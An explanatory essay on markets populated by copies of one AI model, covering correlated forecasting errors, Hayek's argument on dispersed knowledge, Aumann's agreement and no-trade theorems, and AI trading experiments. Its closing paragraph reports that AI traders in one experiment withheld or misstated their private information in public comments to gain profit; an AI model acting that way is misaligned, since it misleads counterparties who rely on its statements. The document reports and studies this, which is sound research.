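# Markets populated by copies of one AI model

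## What a market combines, and what copies of one model have in common

Markets let people exchange assets, and they produce prices, which people who never trade use as estimates of what those assets are worth. A bank looks at a firm's share price before lending to it, and a newspaper quotes betting odds as the chance that a candidate wins. A price can be a better estimate than any single trader's, because traders know different things and make different mistakes. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that prices pool knowledge in this way.

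AI systems have begun to trade alongside people. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) notes that the American broker Robinhood announced in May 2026 that customers can connect their own AI agents to their accounts. An AI agent is a program built on an AI model, and many customers may pick the same model. Thousands of accounts with different owners would then run on copies of one model, with the same training and blind spots. How much an observer could still learn from a price would depend on what the copies have in common.

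### How trading produces a price

A prediction market is an exchange for contracts such as one that pays $1 if a company's profit next quarter exceeds $1 million, and nothing otherwise. A trader who puts the chance at 60% values this contract at 60 cents. Chen and Pennock (2010) explain in *Designing Markets for Prediction* that such a trader makes money by buying whenever the price is below 60 cents and selling whenever it is above. Buying raises the price and selling lowers it, so each trader moves the price towards their own estimate. The price settles when no trader is willing to take on more risk for the profit that is left. Traders with more money or more willingness to take risks move the price further, so it settles at roughly an average of the traders' estimates, weighted by the money behind each.

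The standard for judging that price is fundamental value, which is what an asset is worth given the payments it will make, regardless of its current price. A share's payments are mainly dividends. The profit contract pays either $1 or nothing, and everyone learns which when the company reports.

Not every order brings the price closer to fundamental value. Noise traders place orders that carry no information about that value, such as a family selling shares to mend a roof or an investor acting on a stale rumour. Black (1986), in *Noise*, argued that noise makes prices somewhat inefficient but also makes trading possible. An informed trader needs somebody to trade with, and if everyone else is informed too, any offer to sell suggests that the asset is overpriced. Noise traders lose money on average, and their losses pay informed traders for bringing information to the market. Ross, So and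 colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, simulated noise traders by drawing their orders at random around zero.

Some prediction markets do without a human counterparty. A program stands ready to trade with anybody at a price that a formula sets, and the usual formula is the logarithmic market scoring rule, which comes from the economist Robin Hanson; Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, gives the mathematics. For a yes-or-no question the program counts the Yes shares (q_Y) and the No shares (q_N) that traders hold, each of which pays $1 if its answer proves right, and sets the price of Yes at

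p = e^(q_Y/b) / (e^(q_Y/b) + e^(q_N/b)),

where b, the liquidity parameter, fixes how many shares it takes to move the price. With b = 100 and no shares sold, Yes costs 50 cents. A trader who buys 100 Yes shares pays about $62 in all and leaves the price at 73 cents. Each share costs more than the last, so a trader who cares only about the expected profit on this one trade buys until the price equals their own estimate and then stops. Whoever sponsors the market covers the program's losses, which in this example cannot exceed b × ln 2, about $69. Galanis ran AI traders on this rule, and so did Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, both with the equivalent of b = 100.

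Under this rule, the price after a trade can be one trader's estimate rather than an average. It combines all the traders' knowledge only if each trader treats the current price as evidence of what earlier traders knew, or lacks the money to move it all the way to their own estimate. In either case, the gain over a single forecaster comes from differences in the traders' errors. Suppose a share is worth $50. If five traders estimate $60 and five estimate $40, their average is exactly right. If all ten estimate $60, the average is also $60, and adding a thousand traders with the same estimate would not change it.

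### Weights, context and temperature

A language model's weights are numbers, often billions of them, that are set during training and normally stay fixed while the model is in use. They contain what the model has learned, including its rough expectations about how companies and markets behave. All copies of a model have the same weights.

Context is everything a copy receives to read for a task: instructions, data, private signals and past trades. A language model has no memory of its own from one call to the next, so the software in Galanis's experiment wrote a new prompt for every turn, with the market's rules, the trades so far, and the trader's holdings and private information. In eight of the twelve original teams, all three traders ran on the same model, and their prompts distinguished them from one another. In the easier versions of the game, each trader had one fact that the other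 two lacked.

Shared weights therefore do not imply shared context. Three copies of a model can know three different things.

Copies can also disagree when their contexts are identical. A language model computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, and software picks one at random according to those probabilities. At a temperature setting of 0, the software always picks the most likely option, and at higher settings it picks unlikely ones more often. Even at 0, a commercial service can give different answers to the same prompt. Thinking Machines' engineering post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this mainly to changes in how busy the server is, which change the number of requests it processes in each batch. Batch size can change the order in which the chip adds numbers, and because the chip rounds as it goes, a different order can give a slightly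 different sum. When one copy answers 62% and another 58% for these reasons, the difference carries no information about the asset.

### The prior, the evidence, the interpretation and the goal

Someone who calls two AI traders "the same" may mean any of four things, and they affect a price differently.

The prior is what a trader believes before receiving any private information, such as how often firms of a certain kind reach their profit targets. Copies of one model get their prior from training, and they share it unless someone writes a different one into their context. If the shared prior is too optimistic, it biases all their estimates in the same direction, most of all when they have little evidence to correct it.

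Copies get their evidence through context, so it can differ between them as much as it does between human traders. A copy that works for a shipping firm can read freight bookings that a copy at a pension fund never receives. But if the owners all supply the same news feed, the copies share evidence as well as a model. Traders using different models would also share evidence if they read that feed, so a common source of information is a separate problem from a common model.

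The way copies interpret evidence is harder to vary. Two copies may listen to different companies' earnings calls but share a habit, such as treating a chief executive's caution as bad news. If the habit is wrong, both will err in the same direction. *Interpreted and generated signals* (Hong and Page, 2009) distinguishes two kinds of signal. A generated signal is a noisy reading of the world, like a thermometer's. An interpreted signal is a prediction that someone derives from what they observe, using their own scheme for making sense of it. Economists commonly assume that traders' signals are independent of one another, given the truth. Hong and Page find this a reasonable benchmark for generated signals but an unlikely one for interpreted signals. An AI trader's estimate is an interpreted signal, even when nobody else has seen the document it is based on.

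A common interpretation of evidence can help traders learn from one another's trades, though. The textbook traders of finance theory share both a prior and a model of how the world produces evidence. Mailath and Samuelson (2019), in *The Wisdom of a Confused Crowd*, point out that when traders reason from different models, it is no longer obvious that a price conveys their information. Copies come closer to the textbook case than people do. When one copy buys, another can in principle infer what the buyer had read by asking what evidence would have led it to do the same.

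Finally, goals come largely from instructions. Galanis told some traders to maximise their profit on the current round and others to maximise it over all the rounds they would trade in. If every copy is told to maximise its own profit, their interests conflict despite the identical instructions, because one trader's gain is often another's loss. A thousand copies told to raise the value of one fund share a goal. Copies can have identical prompts in either situation, so the wording alone is not enough to tell whether they are rivals.

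### How many forecasters a crowd of copies is worth

A short calculation gives the price of shared error. Let N traders estimate the same value. Their errors are zero on average over many questions, and each trader's errors have variance σ² (the average of their squares), so the traders are equally accurate. Let ρ be the correlation between any two traders' errors, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. The error of the average is the sum of the N errors divided by N. Squaring that sum gives N terms worth σ² each and N(N−1) cross terms worth ρσ² each, so the variance of the average is

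[Nσ² + N(N−1)ρσ²] / N² = ρσ² + (1−ρ)σ²/N.

The term (1−ρ)σ²/N shrinks as traders join. The term ρσ² does not contain N, so no number of traders reduces it. For comparison, N_eff fully independent forecasters would have an average with variance σ²/N_eff. Setting the two variances equal and solving gives the effective number of forecasters:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N−1)ρ).

If ρ = 0.7, about what Begin and colleagues measured among copies of one small open model, ten copies are equivalent to 10/7.3, or about 1.4, independent forecasters. A million copies are equivalent to at most 1/0.7, or about 1.43. If one copy is typically off by $10, the average of ten copies is off by about $8.50, and the average of a million copies by about $8.40. The average of ten independent forecasters of the same quality is off by about $3.20.

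| Error correlation ρ | 10 traders count for | 100 traders count for | A million traders count for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If traders' errors have a pairwise correlation of even 0.1, the average of a million traders' estimates is only about as accurate as the average of ten independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out such limits for dependent sources of information in general and called them "remarkably low".

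A market differs from a plain average because money weights the estimates and traders react to one another. Begin and colleagues acknowledge that N_eff does not follow from the way prices move under the logarithmic rule. They use it as a stand-in and check it against the accuracy of their markets.

Copies of one model have correlated errors even though their answers are separate random draws. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) shows why. The study collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open models to questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. On any one question, a model's answers scattered independently around its typical answer, but that typical answer was itself wrong, by a different amount on each question, and every draw shared the error. This shared error made up 91% of the variance of the errors in the median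 model. Averaging thirty answers cut the error of a single answer by a median of 1.7%, whereas averaging draws centred on the truth would have cut it by 74 to 79%. The models were small and had their reasoning modes switched off, so the percentages may not carry over to the best current systems. All thirty copies also read the same prompt, so the result reflects shared weights and shared context together. Copies with different evidence have more information to combine.

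Raising the temperature lowers ρ but leaves the floor ρσ² unchanged, because random scatter raises each copy's variance σ² in the same proportion as it lowers ρ. In Begin and colleagues' tests, going from a temperature of 0.3 to 1.5 cut ρ from 0.85 to 0.21, which lifts N_eff for ten copies from about 1.2 to 3.4, but accuracy fell from 71% to 62%. N_eff can rise while accuracy falls because it counts independent forecasters as accurate as a single copy, and each copy has become less accurate. Fortuna and Bertalanič saw the same pattern with a smaller increase, from 0.4 to 1.0, which in four models more than quadrupled the spread of the answers but changed the error of a ten-copy average by about 1% at most.

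How to lower the floor depends on where the shared error comes from. Ross and colleagues take the part of a trader's behaviour that the gap between price and fundamental value does not explain, and divide its variance into portions due to the model family, to surroundings common to all traders, and to the individual trader. If these portions were, for illustration, 50%, 20% and 30%, two traders from the same family would have a correlation of 0.7, and two from different families a correlation of 0.2. A market of copies would then be worth at most 1.43 independent forecasters, and a market in which every trader came from a different family at most five. The limit of five remains because switching models does not change the shared surroundings, such as commentary that every trader reads.

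### A bias that every trader shares

The derivation assumed errors that are zero on average. Let every trader instead be too high by the same amount μ on all questions, on top of the errors already described. The expected squared error of the average becomes

μ² + ρσ² + (1−ρ)σ²/N.

A shared mean error μ does not change the formula for N_eff, because correlation measures only how errors vary around their mean. A million traders could have ρ = 0 and an N_eff of one million, and the price would still be off by μ. A low measured correlation therefore does not prove that a price is accurate.

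Fortuna and Bertalanič found biases of this kind. In their main test, all 15 models gave answers that were too high on average, ten of them clearly so. Because the biases ran in the same direction, the average across models was as biased as the typical model. Someone with a record of past questions and answers can correct a constant bias. When the researchers fitted a simple correction to questions with known answers and applied it to new ones, the overall bias went away, but the errors that differed from question to question remained almost exactly as large as before.

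## Hayek's tin market when every trader consults the same model

The calculation of N_eff starts from estimates that traders already have. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) asked who has the knowledge behind such estimates and how other people can use it. His opponents wanted a central board to plan the economy. Hayek granted that if one mind had all the relevant facts, finding the best use of resources would be a matter of logic. But the facts exist only as fragments, often contradictory, in the heads of separate people.

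Hayek conceded that experts may have the best scientific knowledge, because it consists of general rules. But knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place" belongs to whoever is there. A shipper knows which steamer is about to leave half empty, and a manager knows which machine is idle. Little of this gets into statistics, because a statistician has to lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may be what matters. Hayek concluded that the person on the spot has to make the decision.

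Hayek used the tin market to show how little each person needs to know about the rest of the economy. Suppose somebody finds a new use for tin, or a source of supply disappears. Either way the price rises, and firms that use tin cut back without needing to know which happened. Some switch to substitutes, whose prices then rise, so the users of those look for substitutes too. Tens of thousands of people end up using tin more sparingly, though perhaps only a handful know what caused the shortage.

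In this example somebody already knows about the shortage, but competition also uncovers facts that nobody knew, as Hayek argued in *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002, translated from a lecture he gave in German in 1968). People hold races because they don't know in advance who will win, and competition between firms likewise reveals which goods are scarce and which methods are cheap. Much of what people contribute is skill they could not explain to an official, such as a knack for spotting an opportunity once prices show them where to look. Progress also depends on a few people who try something new and, if it works, force their competitors to imitate it.

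### The same market with one adviser

Acemoglu (2023) found it all too easy to imagine a large share of humanity getting its information from the same model. Suppose every mine, smelter and buyer of tin does so, each through its own copy, which reads only that firm's records. A furnace cracks at one smelter, the manager tells the firm's copy, and the copy recommends buying refined tin to meet the firm's contracts. The price goes up. In another country, a maker of food cans that has never heard of the furnace asks its own copy how to respond to the higher price, and the copy recommends a thinner tin coating. Hayek's mechanism works here just as it does with human advisers, because the crack was a local fact that reached a copy whose client could act on it.

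Experiments support this for simple cases. In each of Galanis's prediction markets, three traders, usually copies of one model, held information that together settled a yes-or-no question. In the two easier versions, the median price of the correct answer was almost $1. It fell to 73 cents in a harder version, and to an uninformative 50 cents in the hardest, where traders had to reason through several layers of what they knew about each other's knowledge. Newer models did better in all but the hardest version. The can-maker's task is easier than any of these, because it can respond to the price of tin without working out why the price changed.

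Traders can do worse when they know more about one another. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) had copies of one model trade in small auctions, with three buyers and three sellers who each named a single price. When the copies knew only how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost, copies of Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 94.6% of the possible gains from trade. When they knew everyone's exact values and costs, they achieved 64.1%, because buyers offered less than sellers demanded and profitable trades failed to happen. The effect depends on the model and the game. When pairs of agents bartered two goods, knowing exact values raised the gains of Claude Sonnet 5 from 72.1% to 85.6%. Neither game had a running market price, so these results bear only indirectly on Hayek's claim that a price gives people enough information.

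### What an interview passes on

A copy can use a local fact only if somebody puts it into the copy's context. *Project Deal* (2026), by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tried this with real people and real goods. In December 2025 the company recruited 69 of its employees and gave each $100 to spend. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. The agents then posted listings and haggled on Slack, a workplace messaging service, without consulting the employees again.

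Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. Two runs used only Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Only one run, which used only Opus, led to real exchanges. Its agents listed over 500 items and struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

The prices reflected some of what the owners knew. One seller's agent disclosed that a folding bicycle was about ten years old and needed work, and the buyer's agent used this to argue the price down from $75 to $65. The prices also reflected how much owners valued their items. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining received about $6 more per item, but almost all of the difference came from the higher asking prices they named in their interviews. The instruction to be aggressive had no statistically significant effect of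 its own.

Prices also depended on which model did the bargaining. The same seller's agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $65 when it ran on Opus and for $38 when it ran on Haiku. Across all four runs, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, against a median price of $12. With Opus on both sides, these advantages roughly cancel. But if Opus tends to overrate old bicycles, the error affects both sides, and comparing one all-Opus run with another would not reveal it.

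Some knowledge never reached the agents. One of them bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had, which Anthropic thought a human buyer would probably not have done. Because most of the goods were one-offs, no single price pooled the knowledge of many traders as the price of tin does. Anthropic also didn't run a market in which the employees bargained for themselves, so its figures can't be used to measure how much knowledge was lost by delegating.

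### One way of reading the evidence

The can-maker can use less tin this week without knowing why the price rose, but to plan further ahead it has to guess how long the shortage will last. It could run down its stock and wait, or spend heavily on refitting its factory for aluminium. Human managers would disagree, so some would wait and some would refit. If every can-maker consults the same model, and that model usually treats price spikes as temporary, they all wait, and their stocks all run out at about the same time if the mine has closed for good.

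Differences in the traders' local facts do not remove the error they share through the model. Suppose a hundred firms estimate next year's supply of tin. Gaps in each firm's local evidence typically put its estimate off by 10%, independently of the others, and the model's way of reading evidence adds the same 5% error to every estimate. The average of the hundred estimates is then typically off by 5.1%. Nearly all of that error comes from the model, even though most of each firm's own error comes from its local evidence. If each firm instead had an adviser whose 5% error was independent of the others', the average would typically be off by only 1.1%.

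Tacit knowledge raises a different difficulty. A foreman who can hear that a furnace is about to fail may not be able to put that knowledge into a prompt. Acemoglu inferred from Hayek's remarks about statistics that not even an all-powerful language model could deal with dispersed knowledge of this kind. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, expect AI to capture much more of it. They point out that systems already learn workplace know-how from transcripts and eye-tracking, and that a retailer's head office can learn from sales data things that once only the shopkeeper knew. They accept that rare situations are harder to capture because they leave few records to learn from.

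The effect of captured knowledge on a market of copies depends on where that knowledge goes. If the smelter feeds recordings of its furnace only to its own copy, the firm can trade on what the copy detects, and the price of tin will reflect it. If the developer trains the next model on such recordings, every copy will be able to recognize the sound of a failing furnace, and the smelter will lose an advantage that might have repaid the cost of recording it. Even then, only a copy with a microphone beside this furnace can detect that it is failing today. The foreman's unwritten knowledge can also still affect the market, because he can overrule the copy unless the firm follows its advice automatically.

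### Bets on ideas that look bad

Suppose an engineer invents a way to recover tin from old mine waste, and the evidence so far suggests it will probably fail. If a hundred mine owners decide independently, and each has a 5% chance of trying the method, the chance that at least one tries it is over 99%. If copies of one model advise all hundred owners and rate the method a poor bet, perhaps nobody tries it. The advice may be sound for each mine, but the industry loses because it never finds out whether the method works.

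The philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) make the general case for variety among inquirers in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*. In one of their examples, most researchers settled on stomach acid as the cause of peptic ulcers after a 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria. A few kept working on the bacterial hypothesis, which proved correct. A more uniform profession might have dropped it. They argue that varied groups search more widely and settle less quickly on a wrong answer. Such groups can also leave unlikely ideas to a few members while the rest stay close to the evidence, as the aeronautical community did with the Wright brothers. They see no reason why this would apply only to humans.

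Copies can supply some of this variety. Singer and Garzino Demo distinguish variety that comes from random sampling, from prompts and from the underlying model, and copies lack only the last. They are hopeful about prompts because asking one copy to reason as an economist and another as a political theorist will bring out different features of a crisis. But they warn that a model asked to criticise its own work generally has the same gaps it had when producing that work. Both can be true if a prompt changes what a model focuses on but gives it little new information.

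Random sampling is more useful here than in forecasting, where Begin and colleagues found that a higher temperature reduces accuracy. A search for a new mining method needs only one success, so copies that occasionally recommend a method that is unlikely to work could replace some of the missing experiments. Sampling can still only produce ideas to which the model gives some weight, and an owner would have to supply any others. Singer and Garzino Demo rely on the history of science and mathematical models of group inquiry rather than trials with AI teams, so their work doesn't show how much variety prompts and sampling can restore.

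Experiments would have trouble settling this. Hayek pointed out that only an observer who already knows the facts can check how well competition discovers them, and in that case nobody needs competition to find them. Galanis could score the prediction markets because the experimental design fixed the right answers. Such a test measures how well copies combine the information they are given, but not how many discoveries a market of copies would fail to make.

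### A planner with many terminals

A market in which every firm takes the same advice resembles the central planning that Hayek argued against. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig trace the dispute over planning back to Ludwig von Mises, who argued in 1920 that without private ownership of the means of production there could be no genuine prices for capital goods, and so no efficient plan. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied in the 1930s that a planning board with enough information could set prices and production targets. Hayek answered that the information could never all reach the board.

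Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think that AI weakens this answer. They model a firm with a headquarters and N local managers. If local knowledge cannot leave the managers' heads, the firm produces more when the managers own the assets they work with. If the knowledge can travel, central ownership is sure to produce more when

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N+1)/(N−1)).

Here λ is the factor by which coordination from headquarters multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort, α is the share of that value, before coordination, that the manager could realise alone, and K is the number of outlets whose information headquarters can process. With 100 outlets and α = 0.5, λ has to exceed about 7.6 if K is 20. If AI raises K to 100, λ only has to be slightly above 1.5.

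In their retail examples, a central planner directs many shops. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system run from its headquarters to set when each shop mixed dough and handed out free samples. Walmart linked its stores by satellite to head office, where managers decided what each store would stock.

The tin firms with a common adviser differ from these chains in what they know and what they want. Walmart collects its sales data in one place, whereas the smelter's copy and the can-maker's copy have no access to each other's files, and the price is the only information that passes between them. The cookie shops all work for one company's profit, but the can-maker and a maker of solder each want the tin for themselves. A planner short of tin has to decide whether cans matter more than solder. The firms don't have to agree on that, because the tin goes to whoever will pay more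 for it. Hayek thought a main advantage of markets over organisations was that a market can serve the conflicting aims of all its participants and use what each of them knows. The firms' separate aims and knowledge are also a reason not to treat them as a single agent merely because they share an adviser. And an owner who distrusts the advice can ignore it, while a shop manager has to follow orders.

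In other ways the planner is better placed. It can compare results across all its outlets and notice that the same forecast has failed in most of them, while each tin firm sees mainly its own losses and may blame bad luck. A planner can also order five mines to test the new recovery method while the rest carry on as before. Nobody can give that order to a hundred separate owners, so if their copies all advise against the test, the industry depends on a single judgement, as it would under a planner, but has nobody who can arrange exceptions.

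Separate ownership does not guarantee independent judgement. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect some decisions to stay local even in an economy run entirely by AI, because messages take time and contracts cannot cover every situation, but copies of one model could make all of those local decisions. In a published reply, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the economist Goldfarb argues that AI may spread decisions more widely, because know-how can also move out of headquarters. A restaurant owner could forecast demand as well as a large chain does, and more people could run their own firms. Goldfarb says this depends on wide access to AI, and adds that competition between several models would limit the power of the companies that develop them. A single-model market could offer the wide access without the competition, so many independent owners could all rely on the same model's advice.

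## Whether copies with the same prior trade, and what their prices reveal

Even when owners who take advice from the same model hold different information, their copies may not trade on it, because a copy that understands why another wants to trade may refuse. Suppose an asset will pay either 0 or 100, and every copy starts out thinking these equally likely, so each values it at 50. Copy A then receives a private signal that is right 70% of the time. The signal points to 100, so A values the asset at 70 and offers copy B 60 for it. B has no signal, but it knows that A started from the same belief and would bid 60 only after good news. B therefore also values the asset at 70 and turns the offer down.

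Even if B has a signal of its own, there is no price at which both copies expect to gain from trading. Suppose B's signal is as accurate as A's and independent of it. If it also points to 100, the two signals together make the asset worth about 84, and B refuses to sell for 60. If it points to 0, the signals cancel out, the asset is worth 50 again, and B would gladly sell. A can work out in advance that B will accept only when the asset is worth less than A is paying, so A should never make the offer.

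### Aumann's agreement theorem

The reasoning rests on *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann 1976), which proved that if two people have the same prior, and their updated probabilities for an event are common knowledge between them, then those probabilities are equal. This holds even if their evidence is quite different. A fact is common knowledge when both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Two people meet this condition if they announce their probabilities to each other and trust each other.

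The proof takes a few lines. Let P be the most specific event that is common knowledge between the two traders, and let E be the event they have opinions about. P divides into separate cases P_1, P_2 and so on, according to what trader 1 may have learned. Trader 1's probability for E is common knowledge, so it must be the same number, q₁, in every one of these cases. In each case, then,

p(E and P_j) = q₁ × p(P_j),

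and adding up the cases gives p(E and P) = q₁ × p(P). So q₁ is simply the probability of E given P. Dividing P into the cases that trader 2 may have learned shows that q₂ is also the probability of E given P. Both traders compute it from the same prior, so q₁ = q₂.

Aumann illustrated the theorem with a coin of unknown bias. Two people regard every possible bias as equally likely, and each tosses the coin once in private. One gets heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other gets tails and puts it at 1/3. When they announce these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. Agreement takes longer if they make several tosses and neither knows how many the other made, because an announcement of 2/3 could then also come from three heads in four tosses. Each may then give more weight to their own evidence. They have to keep announcing revised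 probabilities, and the theorem implies that they will eventually agree. Bids in a market have the same weakness, since a bid shows how optimistic a trader is but not how much evidence the trader has.

Two people can know each other's opinions and still disagree, as another of Aumann's examples shows. In it, four states of the world are equally likely, and a contract pays $1 in states 1 and 4. Ann learns only whether the state is one of the first two or one of the last two, so she values the contract at 50 cents either way. Bob learns only whether the state is 4. The true state is 1, so Bob rules out state 4 and values the contract at 33 cents. Each knows the other's valuation, yet they disagree. Bob does not know that Ann knows his valuation, because he cannot rule out state 3, in which she would not know whether it was 33 cents or $1.

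Aumann's example stops there, but an attempt to trade would end the disagreement. Suppose Ann offers Bob 40 cents for the contract. If she had learned that the state was 3 or 4, she would expect Bob to sell only in state 3, when the contract is worthless, so she would not make the offer. Bob can therefore infer from the offer that the state is 1 or 2. He now values the contract at 50 cents too, and declines.

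### The no-trade theorem

Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, proved that this happens in general. Their traders dislike risk and start with holdings that allow no mutually beneficial trade under their initial beliefs. Each then receives private information. The traders have rational expectations, meaning that they correctly understand how others' behaviour depends on what those others know. They also agree on how likely each signal is in each state of the world, which follows if they share a prior. If it is common knowledge that everyone finds a proposed trade acceptable, the proposal must be to trade nothing. *Learning and Belief Based Trade* credits Kreps in 1977 and Tirole in 1982 with related results for traders who are indifferent to risk, so the conclusion does not depend on risk aversion.

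A market without trade can still produce an informative price. When A bids 60, B raises the asking price from 50 to 70, and an onlooker who sees only the quotes can infer that A has good news. Milgrom and Stokey showed that there is always an equilibrium in which price changes reveal all the traders' information. In the other equilibria, price changes still "swamp" each trader's private information, so a trader who has seen the price move no longer needs their own signal.

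A critic on the economics blog Uneasy Money objects that private information would then never be valuable to anyone, which is obviously false. The critic therefore rejects rational expectations as an account of how people form beliefs. The objection is persuasive for human markets, but it is less clear which of the theorem's assumptions fails for copies of one model.

### How well copies meet the assumptions

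Economists have long debated the common prior. The game theorist John Harsanyi defended it by arguing that people who have always received exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann conceded that his own theorem might be evidence against Harsanyi's view, because people who respect each other's opinions still "disagree heartily". He did not think this settled the matter, since such people may suspect each other of systematic biases in weighing evidence.

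The economist Stephen Morris made a more basic criticism in 1995. The rules of probability constrain how a rational person revises a belief in light of evidence, but they do not fix the belief the person starts with. Two people can therefore start with different priors, learn each other's opinions and still disagree without either making a mistake. They could also bet against each other, each expecting to win. In his lecture slides *Trade and Information*, Morris (2009) treated the common prior and common knowledge as separate assumptions, then discussed how finance theorists get around the no-trade results. *Learning and Belief Based Trade* says that the common prior and shared beliefs about other traders' strategies may both be too strong as assumptions about people who have to learn from experience.

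Morris's criticism is much weaker when the traders are copies. Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, quoted in Econlib (2015), say that people with common priors "would believe the same thing given the same information". Copies of one model nearly fit that description, apart from the randomness in their answers. An owner can still write an opinion into a copy's context, but nobody has to argue that the copies should have started with the same prior. Aumann's proof works for any common prior, including a badly mistaken one, so the copies' agreement is not evidence that they are right.

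Common knowledge of rationality is harder for copies to achieve. B refused A's offer because it worked out why A had made it. This inference requires B to know that A is a copy, or at least a trader with the same prior, and most exchanges do not reveal who placed an order. B also has to know that A reasons correctly and is acting on news. If B thinks A is equally likely to be buying because of good news or only because its owner told it to, B values the asset at 60, halfway between 70 and 50, and will sell at any higher price. A also has to foresee how B will interpret the bid.

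### Reasons to trade that remain

Milgrom and Stokey assume that traders start with nothing to gain from exchange, but real owners often can gain from it. If a retired teacher needs cash and a young engineer wants to save, their copies can trade shares at a price that matches both copies' estimate of the shares' value. A can-maker may buy a contract that pays out when tin is expensive, knowingly paying a little more than it is worth on average because it serves as insurance.

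Limits on risk also lead to trades. A fund that may not hold more than 10% of its money in one company has to sell some shares if a price rise takes a holding over that limit, even if its copy thinks the company is as good an investment as before. Other trades come from users' instructions, such as to invest $200 on the first of every month or to sell all shares in tobacco firms. Owners who place such orders are noise traders, so a copy that has news can find somebody to trade with.

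Sampling noise can produce trades between copies that have the same needs, the same instructions and the same evidence. Suppose two copies read the same report on the asset, but sampling leads one to an estimate of 62 and the other to 58, and they trade at 60. The random draw is unrelated to what the asset will pay, so if v is the asset's value, c the context that both copies read and r the draw, then

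E[v | c, r] = E[v | c].

Someone who has read the report learns nothing more about the asset's value by finding out which copy drew the higher estimate. Each copy expects to gain 2 from the trade, but one copy's gain is the other's loss, and both may pay fees. A copy that knew why their estimates differed would not trade on the difference.

The price of 60 may still be useful to people who have not read the report, because it roughly shows the model's assessment of the report. But further trades of this kind add no evidence, so a market of copies could trade heavily while its price contained no more information than a single document.

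### Inferring what other traders know

B's refusal depends on B working out another trader's information from an offer. Galanis tested a similar skill in the prediction markets already described. The traders there dealt with a subsidised program rather than with one another, so the no-trade theorem did not rule out trade, and the experiment could measure how well the traders inferred information from prices.

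The first wave, in January 2026, consisted of 1,772 markets with eight single-model teams and four mixed teams, each of three traders. The outcome depended on three independent facts, each true with probability one half, such as whether sales in a certain country would exceed a million. Every prompt stated these probabilities and added that all three traders accepted them, so even the mixed teams had a common prior. Galanis used four information structures:

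- **Easy.** The contract pays $1 if at least two facts are true, and each trader knows one fact. All three are true. The first trader should move the price to 75 cents, which reveals that the first fact is true, since otherwise the price would be 25 cents. The second trader then knows of two true facts and should move the price to $1.
- **Medium.** The contract pays only if all three facts are true, and the third is false. The third trader knows the answer without having to learn anything from the others.
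- **Hard.** The payment rule is the same, but all three facts are true. The price should go from 25 to 50 cents and then to $1, and the third trader has to infer what both of the others know.
- **Very hard.** The contract pays only if exactly two facts are true, and each trader knows the two facts that the other structures would have given to the other traders. All three are true, so the contract is worth nothing.

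In the very hard structure, a trader has to learn from a price that does not move. The first trader knows that the second and third facts are true, is unsure about the first, and sets the price at 50 cents. If the second and third facts were both false, the price would have gone to 0, so everyone now knows that at least one of them is true. The second trader knows the first and third facts and also leaves the price at 50 cents. If the third fact were false, the second trader would have known the answer and moved the price to 0 or $1. The third trader can therefore infer from the unchanged price that the third fact is true. This trader already knows that the other two are true, and should sell until the price is close to 0.

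In April 2026 Galanis ran 576 more markets with then-frontier models. Three teams each consisted of copies of a single model (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro), and a fourth had one trader running on each of the three. The table compares the two waves. A "right" market ended within 10 cents of the contract's true value, and a "badly wrong" one ended more than 90 cents away.

| Structure | Median price of the correct answer, January | Right, January | Right, April | Badly wrong, January | Badly wrong, April |
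|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | almost $1 | 68.5% | 80.6% | 5.8% | 0% |
| Medium | almost $1 | 69.3% | 100% | 15.2% | 0% |
| Hard | 73 cents | 44.0% | 51.4% | 26.4% | 18.8% |
| Very hard | 50 cents | 18.7% | 16.7% | 30.3% | 10.4% |

The medians make the January teams look more accurate than they were, because nearly a third of the easy markets still missed the true value by 10 cents or more. In the very hard structure, 66% of the April markets ended close to 50 cents, up from 37.6% in January. A price near 50 cents isn't misleading, but it gives no information about the answer.

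The very hard structure is a version of the logic puzzle about people who can see one another's hats or dirty faces but not their own. The January models described the puzzle fairly accurately when asked about it separately, but none appeared to recognise it in the market. Galanis compares them to people, who in laboratory games rarely reason more than two steps about what others think. On this evidence, the endless chain of mutual knowledge in Aumann's theorem poorly describes how AI traders behave, even when they have identical weights.

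Letting traders post public comments, as half of the treatments did, also failed to make prices more accurate, even though three honest comments would have settled the answer. The traders wrote about half as much in public as in their private notes, and they became more likely to withhold or misstate what they knew as the structures got harder. Each trader's instructions were to maximise its own profit, so running on the same model as its rivals gave it no reason to be open.

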